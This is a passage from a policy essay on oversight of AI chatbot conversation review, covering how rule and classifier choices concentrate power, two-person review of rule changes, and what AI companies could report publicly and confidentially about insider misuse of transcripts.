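When fewer people read conversations, the people who decide what the software looks for matter more. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each case can mishandle at most 84 a day, while an engineer who changes a rule or an AI judge's instructions can affect all 10,000. If a bad rule keeps a conversation from being flagged, no reviewer has to dismiss it, so there may be no suspicious decision for an auditor to find. A rule that flags too much can also do harm, for example by sending a political movement's conversations to human readers.

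Honest choices about what to search for can have effects just as large, because whoever sets the search terms decides for hundreds of millions of people. When some users lost touch with reality during long conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI did not see how widespread the problem was. Its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and the company was not yet searching for signs of distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. There was a privacy argument against searching for distress, because doing so collects some of the most intimate conversations in one place.

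Some of this power lies outside the company. *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) says that OpenAI uses a classifier from Thorn, a nonprofit that works against child sexual abuse, and blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. These organisations know much more about abuse material than an AI company does, and sharing their tools avoids duplicated work. But an error in a shared list could spread to every company that uses it.

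A two-person rule suits changes to this software much better than it suits ordinary transcript review. If engineers make 20 important changes a week, a colleague can spend an hour reviewing each one and finish in less than three working days. Before approving a change, the colleague could run the old and new rules on the same invented conversations and see which results differ. The company should also log each change and, where possible, keep the people who write the rules from reading the conversations those rules select.

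A company could have people read a random sample of ordinary conversations to look for threats that the software never flagged, but nearly all the users sampled will have done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to sample only users who have agreed to have their conversations read. Under Private Safety Processing, OpenAI would have to rely on invented conversations and reports from customers.

### What could companies report about their defences?

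The best existing guide to reporting insider threats, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), covers a slightly different danger: employees and contractors who might steal, sabotage or misuse a company's internal AI models. It recommends that developers report on the means, motive and opportunity to do harm.

Lack of skill hardly limits misuse by reviewers. Building a weapon with an AI model takes some skill, but anyone who can read a transcript can leak it. A company therefore has to show that it screens reviewers and responds to warning signs, and above all that its controls give reviewers few chances to misuse what they see.

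Many of the guide's suggestions for reporting on opportunity would work well for transcripts. Developers would report roughly how many employees and contractors have each level of access, how they log and monitor use, and which actions need several people's approval. They would also describe security breaches and test their defences against an insider who has help from a foreign intelligence service.

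The laws behind the guide don't clearly require any of this for reviewers. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, concern catastrophic risks from internal use of AI models. A reviewer who sells a user's medical history causes serious harm, but not a catastrophe in that sense. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a little broader, since companies that sign it must describe all their security measures to the European AI Office. But a company could describe in detail how it protects its models and mention reviewers only briefly.

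Delaney and colleagues recommend sending information about insiders to regulators in a confidential annex. Published details of monitoring and staff vetting could help a malicious insider, which is also why companies rarely publish security test results. Secrecy can also protect staff. If a company with 12 reviewers announced that it had dismissed one, colleagues and former users might work out who it was. Publishing the exact size of a very small team could also encourage someone to look for its members.

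Users need some public information to decide what to confide in a chatbot. They could learn a good deal from rounded totals, which wouldn't help a thief. Anthropic already publishes figures on its bans and appeals that don't reveal how to avoid a ban. Delaney and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission, in its February 2026 risk report, that its security standard did not cover sophisticated insiders. Customers and regulators learned something useful from that admission, and a capable spy had probably already assumed it.

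A company could publish the totals and give regulators the methods in confidence.

| Subject | For the public | For a regulator, in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Rounded number of employees and contractors who can open conversations | Numbers at each level, and the rules for granting access |
| Volume | Number of conversations people opened, by reason | Backlogs and cases per reviewer |
| Second readings | Share of decisions that a second reader changed | How the company chooses which cases to reread |
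| Misuse | Number of confirmed cases, with small numbers grouped | What happened, and how the company found out |
| Testing | Whether an outside organisation tested the controls | The weaknesses it found |

Better monitoring finds more misuse, so each company should also publish how many decisions it audited. A steep rise in the number of conversations staff open could mean the other safeguards are under strain.

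Delaney and colleagues propose a report at least every three months, and a full update within 14 days if new evidence seriously undermines the company's argument that its arrangements are safe. For transcript review, a doubling of the workload or a move to a new outsourcing firm could reasonably trigger an update, because a control that worked for 100 employees in one office may not work for 1,000 contractors working from home.

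The guide also asks developers to include the strongest arguments against their conclusions and to explain anything they leave out. That would help, but regulators still need people who can judge the reports. Rather than rely on a company's own assurances, as New York did with Uber, a regulator could ask for test results as well as descriptions, such as how many fake improper requests the approvers refused and how long auditors took to notice a staged case of improper access.
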